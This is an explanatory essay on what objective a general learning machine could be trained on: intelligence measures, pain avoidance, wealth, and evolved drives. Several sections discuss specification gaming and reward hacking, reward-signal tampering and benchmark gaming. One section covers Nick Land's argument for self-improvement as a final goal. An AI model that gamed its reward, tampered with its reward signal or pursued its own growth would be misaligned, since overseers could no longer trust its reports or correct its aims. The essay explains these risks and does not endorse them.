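# Intelligence as a learning objective, and the alternatives of pain avoidance and wealth creation

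## The question and its terms: objectives, rewards and goals

A machine that learns needs a standard to improve by. In most of machine learning that standard is an objective function, a rule that assigns a number to outcomes or behaviour, and training adjusts the machine step by step to improve the number. The number can come from games won for a chess program, or from messages sorted correctly for a spam filter. Choosing an objective is harder for a machine that should be able to learn nearly anything. Candidates include intelligence itself, avoiding pain, creating wealth, and the drives that animals evolved, such as hunger.

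In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, what the reward function of a general, human-level learner would be. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Sutton replied that the reward function "is arbitrary". In chess it is to win the game, and for a squirrel it may have to do with getting nuts. For animals in general, he said, one would say it is to avoid pain and gain pleasure. He added his own suggestion that there should also be "a component having to do with your increasing understanding of your environment", which he called a sort of intrinsic motivation.

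So the part about pain and pleasure describes animals, and the part about understanding is a proposal. The general claim is that the learning method works with whatever reward a designer supplies. Sutton did not say how much weight understanding should have relative to the rest of the reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and the computer scientist David Silver list hunger, profit, income, exam results and pleasure or pain among many signals that could serve as rewards, and note that one could in principle build a separate agent for each (Silver and Sutton, 2025).

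### Reward, return, policy and value

Suppose an office has a cleaning robot. At each time step, the robot observes its camera image and battery level, then takes an action. It receives a reward of +1 whenever it drops a piece of litter into the bin, −3 if its battery dies and somebody has to carry it to the charger, and 0 otherwise. The reward function is the rule that sets these numbers. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed.

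A single reward is a poor guide to whether an action was wise, because the cost may arrive later. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time, with later ones usually counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action taken at time t, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as immediate ones. As long as γ stays below 1 and the rewards stay within bounds, the sum is finite even for a robot that runs forever.

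Suppose the battery is nearly flat and one piece of litter lies within reach. If the robot grabs it, the rewards are +1 and then −3. If it goes to charge first, it spends two steps earning nothing and then picks up two pieces, for rewards of 0, 0, +1 and +1. Ignoring any later rewards, with γ = 0.9 grabbing the litter returns 1 − 2.7 = −1.7 and charging returns 0.81 + 0.73, or about 1.5, so charging is better. With γ = 0.1 the returns are 0.7 and 0.011, so grabbing the litter is better, even though it strands the robot. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the discount rate is part of what the designers have specified, even if they gave it no thought.

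The value of a situation is the return a robot can expect from there on if it follows a given policy. Standing at the charger earns a reward of 0, but it has a high value when the battery is low. The rewards are part of the problem, but the robot has to learn to predict the values. Temporal difference learning uses these predictions to let a system learn from a distant goal, as Sutton explained to Patel. A chess program's value function predicts whether the program will win. When the program takes an opponent's piece, the prediction rises, and the rise immediately reinforces the move, long before the game ends. Sutton gave a similar account of a founder who spends ten years on a start-up. Each sign of progress raises the expectation of success, and that increase rewards the step that led to it.

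In Sutton's standard picture, an agent has four parts. Besides a policy and a value function, it has perception, which builds a representation of where the agent is, and a world model, which predicts what will follow from its actions. The world model learns from everything the agent senses, and the reward is only a small part of that, though Sutton calls it crucial. So although the choice of objective settles what counts as success, most of what a capable system knows has to come from elsewhere.

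*Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Bilal Taha's account of a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, distinguishes reward from pleasure. It describes pleasure and pain as biological signals of reward and value, and gives the example of an athlete who endures pain in training for the sake of a later achievement. The example doesn't prove the distinction, because an athlete for whom pain simply was negative reward might train just as hard if the expected return from winning outweighed it. The distinction still holds for machines. The robot's −3 is a number in a calculation, and the number alone is no reason to think that the robot feels anything.

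Systems that learn from labelled examples usually have a loss, which training is meant to reduce. Stanford HAI's *What is a Loss Function?* defines it as a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are compared with the correct values. The robot's camera software might have a loss that is large when it mistakes a shoe for litter. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021), Tim Rudner and Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treat objective function, cost function, loss function and reward function as rough equivalents. This is reasonable mathematically, since changing the sign of a loss turns it into a reward. But a labelled example gives the learner the right answer, while a reward only grades the action it tried.

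### Three things called "the objective"

The cleaning robot's "objective" can reasonably mean three things. The first is the training objective, the +1s and −3s used to adjust the robot while it learns. The second is the standard the people in the office judge it by, which is a tidy floor, no broken mugs and nobody's notes in the bin. The third is the learned goal, which is whatever the robot actually pursues after training.

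Rudner and Toner make nearly the same distinctions using a robot that has to move a mug. The "ideal specification" is what the designers want, which is for the robot to move the mug quickly without breaking anything. The "design specification" is the formula they write down, with penalties for slowness, for a wrong final position and for coming too close to other objects. The "revealed specification" is what the robot does in the world. This differs from a learned goal, which is a hypothesis about what lies behind the observed behaviour. A robot that picks up every piece of litter might be aiming for clean floors, a full bin, or a camera image with no litter in it. On an ordinary day nobody could tell which. The difference would show if the robot could sweep litter under a rug, which would clear the camera image without cleaning the floor or filling the bin.

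A system can satisfy the literal wording of its training objective without achieving the outcome people intended, like a student who copies the homework instead of learning the material. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming, and it is also commonly called reward hacking. Animals can do this too. Rudner and Toner retell the story of a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler rewarded it with fish for bringing in trash. The dolphin hid trash in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces to get more fish for the same litter. A robot that gets +1 for each piece of trash could do the same.

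A robot's training objective is distinct from the goal it learns, because a robot trained to optimize a number will not necessarily pursue that number.

The word "loss" alone causes much confusion, because people who argue about trained systems use it in at least four ways. It can mean the physical computation, which is the numbers that a chip produces during training and that change the network. It can also mean the mathematical function, the idealised object about which people prove theorems. Both belong to the training objective, and they normally agree, but they differ if something interferes with the hardware. This makes signal tampering (changing the sensor, record or channel that carries the reward instead of the situation it reports) hard even to describe in the mathematics. By convention, the reward calculation lies outside the agent, where the agent cannot change it at will, although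 a real robot may carry the circuit inside its own casing.

People also speak of a loss that is "aligned with" a human purpose, which is a claim about how the training number relates to the human standard. This could mean that only clean floors score well, or that training on the loss will produce a robot that cleans. Neither implies the other, because a perfect scoring rule is useless for training if an untrained robot never scores, and a crude rule may still produce a decent cleaner. Finally, people say that a system "wants" low loss, which is a claim about the learned goal. This is also ambiguous, since the system might steer towards a low number in the memory cell where the loss is stored, or towards predictions that come true. The two goals look alike until someone tampers with the cell.

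The online reading note *Rich Sutton* summarises Sutton's 2016 essay on the definition of intelligence, which uses the thermostat as a test case for when a system has a goal. Borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Sutton proposes that a system has a goal when thinking of it that way helps us understand its behaviour. On this view, a goal depends on both the system and its observer. We can then say that a system has learned a goal without claiming that it has inner wishes, but that description is only as good as the predictions it yields, especially in situations that training never covered.

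### Final goals, sub-goals and the reward hypothesis

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that "goal" has two meanings in reinforcement learning. It can mean maximising the return or a concrete accomplishment, such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. Most such accomplishments are sub-goals, pursued because they help to reach something else, whereas a final goal is pursued for itself. For the cleaning robot, charging the battery and learning where people tend to drop things are both sub-goals.

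Rewarding a sub-goal directly can lead a program to achieve it at the expense of the main goal. A chess program that earns points for capturing pieces, for example, may learn to capture pieces but lose games. The usual advice is to reward winning and let the program learn what helps it win.

The candidates for a general objective differ in whether they are normally sought as ends or as means to other goals. Most people want money for what it buys, but if a machine's reward were profit, training would select for making money itself. Animals avoid pain without first working out what avoiding it is good for. Understanding can be an end or a means. Understanding one's surroundings helps with almost any ambitious goal, so an agent might come to seek it without being rewarded for it, yet Sutton would also include it in the reward. Intelligence is in the same position. Much of the disagreement over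 what to reward is about whether a machine needs a direct reward for something it would acquire anyway while pursuing other goals.

The whole approach rests on Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Taha dates to 2004. The hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum, over time, of a single number that the agent receives. Sutton also likes to cite John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the "computational part of the ability to achieve goals". Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) observe in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that the hypothesis and this definition together imply that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

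Bowling and colleagues did not try to show that the hypothesis is simply true or false. They treated a goal as a preference between possible histories of what an agent observes and does, and worked out what the preference must be like for a reward to express it. Four of their conditions are the standard ones of utility theory. The preference must compare any two prospects, for instance, even if only to be indifferent between them, and it must not run in circles. The fifth concerns time. In effect it requires that the worth u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h has the form

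u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

which is a reward for the step plus a discounted share of the worth of the rest. The return above has the same shape, except that the discount here may vary from step to step. A rule that forgives the cleaning robot its first broken vase and punishes the second does not fit, unless the robot's observations include a count of vases. Bowling and colleagues also extend the result to the case where one party holds the preference and another does the learning, which is the situation of a designer with a machine.

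Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes", as Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that designers should know that writing a goal as a reward rules out values that cannot be compared with one another.

### What is in dispute

With these terms in place, Patel's question about the reward function splits into three.

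Using intelligence itself as the objective would require a numerical measure of it. McCarthy's definition makes such a measure awkward to find, because if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, maximising a machine's intelligence still requires specifying which goals it should be able to achieve.

Pain avoidance, wealth creation and evolved drives each favour some behaviour and leave some loophole. They might also lead a machine to explore in much the same way and build much the same world models. If so, the choice between them would affect what the machine does with its capability more than how capable it becomes.

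Sutton thinks a general intelligence needs an explicit objective. Without goals, he told Patel, a thing is "just a behaving system". He doesn't count predicting text as a goal, though Patel does. Silver and Sutton concede that an agent built around one signal does not look like an assistant that people can steer, and they sketch a reward function that changes with its user. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and output a single number as the reward. That number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would correct the network when it picked the wrong signals. The lower-level reward would therefore vary between users, but the objective above it would still be user satisfaction.

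## Using a measure of intelligence as the objective

To train a machine on intelligence itself, its designers would have to express intelligence as a number. The best-known attempt is by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they condensed psychologists' definitions of human intelligence into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their longer article, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), develops this definition into a formula step by step.

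### The formula

The universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

An environment is anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a maze, a board game or a simulated stock market. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed computer called the reference machine. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight.

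The cap on total reward serves the same purpose as the discount rate in the cleaning robot example. An agent with γ = 0.95 plans only about 20 steps ahead, and for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure of intelligence, but each value of γ would have given them a different one.

The weights are unequal because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because an intelligent guesser prefers simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty, since an environment with a very long description is still easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

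The formula gives Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a very low score, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple program that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher. A program that also stores its own last two actions scores higher again, since it can learn a game that rewards alternating between "up" and "down". Looking two rewards ahead helps in a game with a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small immediate reward and climbing gives none until the ride down. The highest score goes to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which no computer can run exactly. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

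### Why the measure still needs goals

V is a total of rewards, so the formula already contains reward functions. A maze with cheese at the left end and the same maze with cheese at the right end count as two environments. Maximising universal intelligence therefore means maximising a weighted total of rewards across all computable goals, and the designers have to choose the weights.

Legg and Hutter write that an agent could perhaps be intelligent in some abstract sense without any objective, but its intelligence "would have no observable consequences". They also point out that a universe contains no rewards for anybody in particular. A reward is an interpretation of what has happened, as pain is an interpretation of touching a hot stove. If the agent controlled that interpretation, the measure would become meaningless, because the perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward all the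 time. Strictly, their framework therefore needs a separate goal system between the agent and the world, and they treat it as part of the environment only for convenience.

Prediction is different, because a scorer can grade it without deciding what anyone should want. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 80%. One standard rule charges a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. If it rains, the penalty is 0.32 bits, while a forecaster who had said 50% would pay 1 bit. The weather supplies the right answer. The Hutter Prize, a contest to compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, works in the same way, since a program that can guess the next letter needs fewer bits to store it. *Universal Intelligence* put the best compressors of the time at about 1.5 bits per character and people at about 1. (Somebody still has to pick the text,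 so the scoring isn't free of all choices, only of choices about what the predictor should bring about.)

Steering has no such answer key. Even if the cleaning robot could predict perfectly where a mug will land for every possible push, anyone grading its pushes would still have to decide whether the mug should be on the shelf or in the bin.

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six kinds of definition and finds the same gap in those based on prediction. Chen considers them strong in explanatory power and practical to test, but unable to explain how predictions connect with behaviour and benefit. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict together with the ability to gain from the predictions. This reintroduces goals, since what counts as a gain for a robot depends on its purpose.

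### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The complexity of an environment depends on the computer that runs the program. A few lines in one programming language may take pages in another. Take just two environments, a coin-guessing game and a trading game, and two agents. Agent A scores 0.9 in the coin game and 0.1 in the trading game. Agent B scores 0.5 and 1.0. On one reference machine the coin game has complexity 3 and the trading game 10, which makes their weights 1/8 and 1/1024. On another machine the complexities are the other way round. (Real environments would have much longer programs. The small numbers only keep the arithmetic readable.)

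| Reference machine | Weight of coin game | Weight of trading game | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game is simpler | 1/8 | 1/1024 | 0.113 | 0.063 |
| Trading game is simpler | 1/1024 | 1/8 | 0.013 | 0.125 |

Neither agent has changed, yet A is well ahead on one machine and B is far ahead on the other.

A theorem limits how much a change of machine can alter any complexity. The limit is the length of the translation program that one universal computer must load to imitate the other. The weights can still change a lot because they are powers of two. A difference of seven bits, as in the example, multiplies or divides a weight by 128. *Universal Intelligence* says that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but that the effect should be minor for highly intelligent agents when both machines are simple.

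Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that the effect can be arbitrarily large, even for AIXI. They mainly use a reference machine on which a trap has a very short program. For example, the trap might behave exactly like the ordinary world as long as the agent sits still, but give zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. An agent that starts with a strong belief in this trap will sit still unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Because the trap and the ordinary world look the same while it sits still, the agent never collects evidence against its belief.

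A predictor with equally odd starting assumptions corrects them because it observes what happens next, whatever it predicted. When the sequence is computable, changing the reference machine changes the number of prediction errors only by a constant. The agent has no such guarantee, because its caution keeps it from making the observations that would correct its assumptions.

Leike and Hutter use this to show that an AIXI built on the wrong machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also show that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, there is a machine on which it gets almost the highest possible score. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

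How much this matters depends on whether one can rule out such machines. Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has a good definition of a natural one. Markus Müller had earlier looked for a stable average over all machines, based on how easily they imitate each other, but no such average exists. Requiring short translation programs between machines doesn't rule out the trap machines either. Suppose a trap holds the agent unless it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward. The trap machine then needs at most ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translation in the other direction mainly has to describe the protected policy, which can be as simple as "do nothing". The requirement also leaves open which machine to translate to. Hibbard (2008) had already argued in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that the measure is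 biased unless one restricts the reference machine in some way.

The objection may not matter much when sensible agents are compared on a sensible machine. It is more serious for an objective, because training would push the agent towards whatever the chosen machine weights heavily. Whichever machine is chosen, the weighting also makes the score depend mostly on simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but performance in the rest almost completely determines the score. An agent could therefore improve greatly in complex environments while its score barely changed.

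### Efficiency in acquiring skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. He argues that skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice, so developers with unlimited data can make a system as skilled as they like. Observers can infer a general ability to learn from a person who plays chess well, because nobody is born knowing chess, but they can't infer it from a program built to play chess.

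He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. A learning system practises a task and produces what he calls a skill program, which performs only that task and cannot learn by itself. During practice, the task presents a situation, the current skill program responds, and the learning system gets feedback and revises the program. After practice, the final skill program faces new situations on its own. The learning system's intelligence is how much skill it gained relative to its initial knowledge and its experience, taking into account how far the new situations differed from the old ones.

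If two systems become equally good at a card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million, Chollet's measure rates the quick learner far higher. It would count a chess program's built-in library of openings as prior knowledge. *Universal Intelligence* gives some credit for learning quickly, because slow learners miss rewards, but it deliberately ignores the computing resources used. The paper argues that if a rat had human abilities, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

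Under Chollet's definition, someone still has to choose the goals. The definition includes a function that assigns a value to each level of skill at each task, which he says sets its "subjective frame of reference". To measure human-like intelligence, for instance, one would assign no value to tasks that play no part in human life. He also assumes that the learning system is trying to produce good skill programs, and explicitly leaves aside why it should. Designers could use the measure to decide which systems to prefer, but it does not give the system itself a motive.

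He does want a definition of intelligence to work as an objective function in a loose sense, as a "North Star" for the field. Using his measure as a literal training objective would require an approximation, because it is built on the same notion of shortest programs as Legg and Hutter's and can't be computed exactly. The approximation would have to estimate how much a system knew about a task before it began to practise, which is hard for a network trained on a large part of the internet.

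### Obstacles in practice

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter candidate, and some of those keep running with no sign of whether they will ever finish. Even rough substitutes take a lot of computation. An earlier intelligence test, the C-test, had to run more than two trillion programs to establish the complexity of a single program of 15 symbols.

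Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, got around the problem with a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight instructions, and used each program as an environment. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so simple environments automatically get more weight. Each program reads the agent's actions from a tape and writes back a reward and an observation. Legg and Veness discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 steps of computation per turn. They ran the others twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that random play would score zero.

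They then tested several learning agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs per test. With 100,000 turns per environment, the agents ranked as they expected. Random play scored lowest, followed by an agent that only tracked which action had the highest average reward, then three versions of Q-learning (a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation), and finally MC-AIXI, a workable approximation of AIXI, which scored highest. With fewer turns, MC-AIXI ranked lower, apparently because its more complicated world model takes longer to learn. More planning per turn consistently raised its score.

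This is decent evidence that the formula can rank simple learners sensibly. But Legg and Veness tried only one reference machine, with small variations such as a different number of symbols on the tape, and they acknowledge that the choice matters. On a machine resembling the language Lisp, they write, environments based on lists would weigh more, and the fastest way to raise an agent's score would be to make it good with lists. An agent that trained on AIQ would likewise get good at guessing what short BF programs do. Legg and Veness found many programs of only about 30 symbols incomprehensible. They also mention a related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, which used environments with only three to nine states. People did no better on it than basic Q-learning, which uses a lookup table, so the test measures something narrower than intelligence.

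Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who works on evolving and self-improving systems, raises a different objection in *AI-GAs* (2019). Even a perfect test of general intelligence would make a bad training signal, he argues, because the reward would be sparse and deceptive. It is sparse if an untrained network fails every part of the test, since a score of zero gives no hint about which change would help. It is deceptive if the changes that raise the score now lead away from the ones that would raise it most in the end. Memorising old exam papers has this effect on students. (Clune's worry is related to the case for novelty search, which rewards new behaviour and ignores progress towards the target.)

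The Legg-Hutter measure is only partly sparse, because it includes very simple environments where a slightly better learner already earns slightly more. It can still be deceptive, in that changes that raise the score now may lead away from higher scores later. Adding partial credit along the way creates the same problem as giving a chess program points for capturing pieces, because the trainer has to guess which steps lead to intelligence.

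### Training a system to learn

Meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones, is the closest to a working version of this idea. It fits Chollet's argument fairly well, since he holds that skill at a single task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range.

An early example is *RL²: Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning* (2016), in which Duan, Schulman and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The network played several rounds of the same task, such as a row of slot machines with unknown odds, and kept its memory between rounds. Its memory was wiped before each new task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusted the network's connections to raise the total reward over all the rounds of a task. Trying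 a bad slot machine lowers the reward at first, but remembering the result can raise it later, so the network learned to explore early and exploit later. After training, the connections stayed fixed and all further learning took place in the memory. On slot-machine problems, the network performed nearly as well as algorithms that mathematicians had designed for the purpose, and in visual mazes it could use what it had seen in one round to reach the target sooner in the next.

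The objective here closely resembles the formula for Υ. It averages, over many environments, the reward that an agent collects while it learns. However, the researchers replace the set of all computable environments with a set they can build, and the weights 2^(−K(μ)) with each task's frequency in training. This makes the objective computable. It also makes the choice of goals explicit, because someone has written the task generator.

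Legg and Veness had suggested that a reference machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics would bring the measure closer to the real world, though it would be hard to develop. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agent Team, 2023) describes AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated world of roughly that kind. The world can generate more than 10^40 different tasks, which vary in layout, goals and the rules for what happens when two objects touch. The agent often can't see the rules and must discover them by experiment. Training concentrated on tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent's current level. Given several attempts at a new task, AdA improved within minutes, at roughly the pace of human players. All of the test tasks came from the same simulated world, so the result supports fast learning within a family of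 problems but doesn't show how well AdA would learn outside it.

In RL² and AdA, people still wrote the algorithm that adjusted the network. *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) automated part of that work. The researchers ran a population of agents in many environments, all using the same learning rule, which was itself a neural network. The rule took an agent's actions, predictions and rewards as input and produced targets towards which the agent should shift its policy and predictions. An outer training process adjusted the rule so that agents using it collected more reward. The researchers did not define in advance what some of the predictions meant, so the process could discover new quantities for agents to predict.

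The rule the team discovered on 57 Atari games scored 13.86 on those games, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 1. This figure averages the middle half of the results so that a few extreme games don't dominate. The rule beat every published rule designed by people, including DeepMind's earlier MuZero. It also beat established methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used in the discovery. This is better evidence that the rule is general than the Atari score, which might only show that it fits Atari. A second rule, discovered on 103 environments, did better still on other tests, such as the survival game Crafter. More variety in training therefore gave a more general learner, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to approach general intelligence this way.

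Even so, the outer process measured game scores, not intelligence. The learning rule improved because better learning produced higher scores. A rule from this process is good at learning the kinds of goals that the designers put into the collection. Only tests outside the collection can show whether it is good at learning in general.

### When a benchmark stands in for intelligence

Researchers who want to measure general intelligence usually use a benchmark. Chollet warns that optimising for a single metric tends to produce systems that take shortcuts on whatever the metric doesn't measure. His example is Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, where winning models are often too specialised for the contest to use on the real problem behind it.

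ARC-AGI-3, a later test in Chollet's series, is a clearer example. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, and puts a system into small interactive games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published on the day of the model's release in September 2026, reports two results. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and manages what it can still see of earlier moves. The same model scored 99.9% with another harness, which used context-management features that OpenAI had designed.

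The 37-point gap came from the setup around the model, so neither figure measures the model alone. The foundation uses 62.7% for comparisons with other companies' models. The higher figure is also defensible, because people solve problems with notebooks, and if a system will always come with its memory tools, the model and tools should arguably be tested together. Even the lower figure is far above the best score when the benchmark came out in March 2026, which was about 0.5%.

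Using the benchmark score as an objective is a problem because developers can raise it by working on the model, the harness or the fit between them, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone which of these improved. On Chollet's definition, a harness that suits the games particularly well would count as prior knowledge, and the system should get less credit for skill that depends on it, but the benchmark's percentage score doesn't include this deduction. A developer who optimises hard for the score may therefore achieve it without building a system that has a broad ability to learn, which is reward hacking at the level of a research programme.

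### Intelligence as the machine's own goal

So far, intelligence has been the standard by which designers judge a machine. A machine's own final goal might also be to become more intelligent. The philosopher Nick Land defends something like this in *Intelligence and the Good*, an essay on his blog Xenosystems. He writes that from the perspective of intelligence optimisation, "more intelligence is of course better than less intelligence". He thinks even a dim and confused struggle towards more intelligence is good in itself, because it is self-improving.

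In *Against Orthogonality*, another essay from the blog, Land argues that the only drives one can expect in every advanced mind are those that help with nearly any goal, such as gaining resources and improving oneself. He adds that whatever living things now pursue for its own sake began as a means to something else. He therefore sees nothing strange in a mind that pursues such means for their own sake, and finds it odder for a mind to put some arbitrary end above its own growth.

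The history may be right, but it isn't evidence for intelligence in particular. Hunger evolved because it helped animals survive and reproduce, but animals came to want food itself. If means regularly become ends, many different ends could result. Even if any capable agent has reason to want intelligence, Land still needs to show that it will want intelligence above everything else. For example, a person may need money for any plan they might have and still care more about the plan than the money.

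A related proposal defines intelligence without fixing a goal first. It counts an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve the sub-goals that are useful for almost any final goal. For example, it would be unfair to judge a machine whose goal is to make paperclips by how many staples it makes. But that machine and one whose goal is to make staples would both need energy, materials and knowledge of physics, so one could compare how well they get them. The phrase "tends to" allows for bad luck, as Legg and Hutter's average over environments does.

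Measuring intelligence by the resources an agent gathers, such as energy, knowledge and influence, is attractive because it separates ability from the particular goal, as ordinary talk about intelligence does. But answering a hard mathematics question takes intelligence without requiring a stock of energy or influence, so gathering resources seems to be something intelligent agents do in long tasks rather than intelligence itself. The score also still depends on the agent's goals as well as its ability. An agent that wanted to shut itself down as soon as possible would score close to zero however cleverly it did so, and an impatient agent would score lower than a patient one with the same skills. The measure also needs weights, so someone has to decide how much energy is worth how much knowledge.

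Under another version, which leaves out resources, an agent is intelligent if it can set itself many different goals and steer towards them. This is closer to what people mean by a general ability, but being able to reach many goals does not determine which one to pursue. An agent could coherently have the final goal of widening the range of goals it could reach, and that would give it a direction. It would then keep acquiring knowledge, energy and computing power, and would use them for anything else only if doing so made it more capable.

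Such a machine would also face its designers' original problem of choosing which tasks count towards intelligence and how much weight to give each. Without those choices, it couldn't determine whether getting better at proving theorems or at persuading people would add more to its intelligence.

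## Evolved drives as built-in objectives

Animals evolved intelligence without anyone measuring it. Natural selection selects designs for fitness, or reproductive success, but an individual animal knows nothing about fitness. It learns from drives such as hunger, thirst and pain, which reward or penalise it from birth. A designer could likewise give a machine a few built-in drives and never score its intelligence.

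### Slow scores and fast signals

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen describes evolution and learning as optimisation on two levels. The outer level has a slow loss that is very hard to cheat, such as death or, for a company, bankruptcy. The inner level has losses that arrive quickly and often but may be misleading. The outer level shapes the inner one, which does most of the learning.

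An animal that could learn only from how many offspring it left couldn't tell from that number which of its actions had helped. This is the credit assignment problem, which Branwen illustrates with a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Over the years its staff make perhaps a billion decisions about premises, adverts and hiring, but the outcome carries at most one bit of information, or a billionth of a bit per decision. If the business fails, nobody can tell from the failure whether to blame the accountant, the research budget or the choice of city.

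Evolution makes good variants more common among survivors over many lives, without identifying which decisions made the difference. This is extremely wasteful, and a learner can do better by using information about its own workings. Branwen cites Andrej Karpathy's program for the video game Pong. If the program plays 100 games of 200 decisions each and wins 12, it makes all 2,400 decisions from the won games slightly more likely and the other 17,600 slightly less likely. Good shots in lost games become less likely too, but over thousands of games a good shot turns up more often in wins, so the errors average out. The program can calculate how each connection in its network contributed to each decision, so it can adjust the connections directly. In one comparison on Atari games, methods of this kind needed between a third and a tenth as much play as an evolutionary method.

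Drives speed up learning further because they give feedback long before an animal's life ends. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calls them "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. An animal that spits out a bitter berry has rejected a poison that might otherwise have killed it. Many animals died before evolution linked bitterness with poison, but an animal that inherits the link can respond within a second. Selectors that evolved later tend to help animals avoid harm further in advance. For example, pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, but an animal that can imagine the pain will walk round the bush.

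These quick judgments can be wrong, since some sweet fruits are poisonous. Selection corrects only systematic mistakes that reduce the number of offspring, and even then the correction takes generations. Hunger evolved where food was scarce, and it works badly for people where food is abundant.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this picture into a precise problem. They start with a learner A, whose learning algorithm stays the same throughout, and a set of reward functions it could have. There is also a collection of environments and a fitness function F that scores a whole life. If A lives in an environment E with the reward function r, the result is a history h of everything it observed and did. The optimal reward function r* is the one with the highest average fitness:

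r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h) over all environments E

The learner tries to maximise r and has no access to F. A search over reward functions stands in for evolution. The general task is now known as the optimal reward problem, which is also the title of Sorg's 2011 dissertation.

In the first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms. One corner always had food and another had water, but the corners changed between lives. Each step on which the agent was not hungry added one point of fitness, and a meal satisfied it for only one step. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, the agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step.

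Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based reward also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a lot, because agents penalised too heavily for thirst kept drinking and didn't eat often enough.

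Water is useful in all of these environments, so building thirst into the reward function helps. But the agent has to learn where the water is, because its location differs from life to life.

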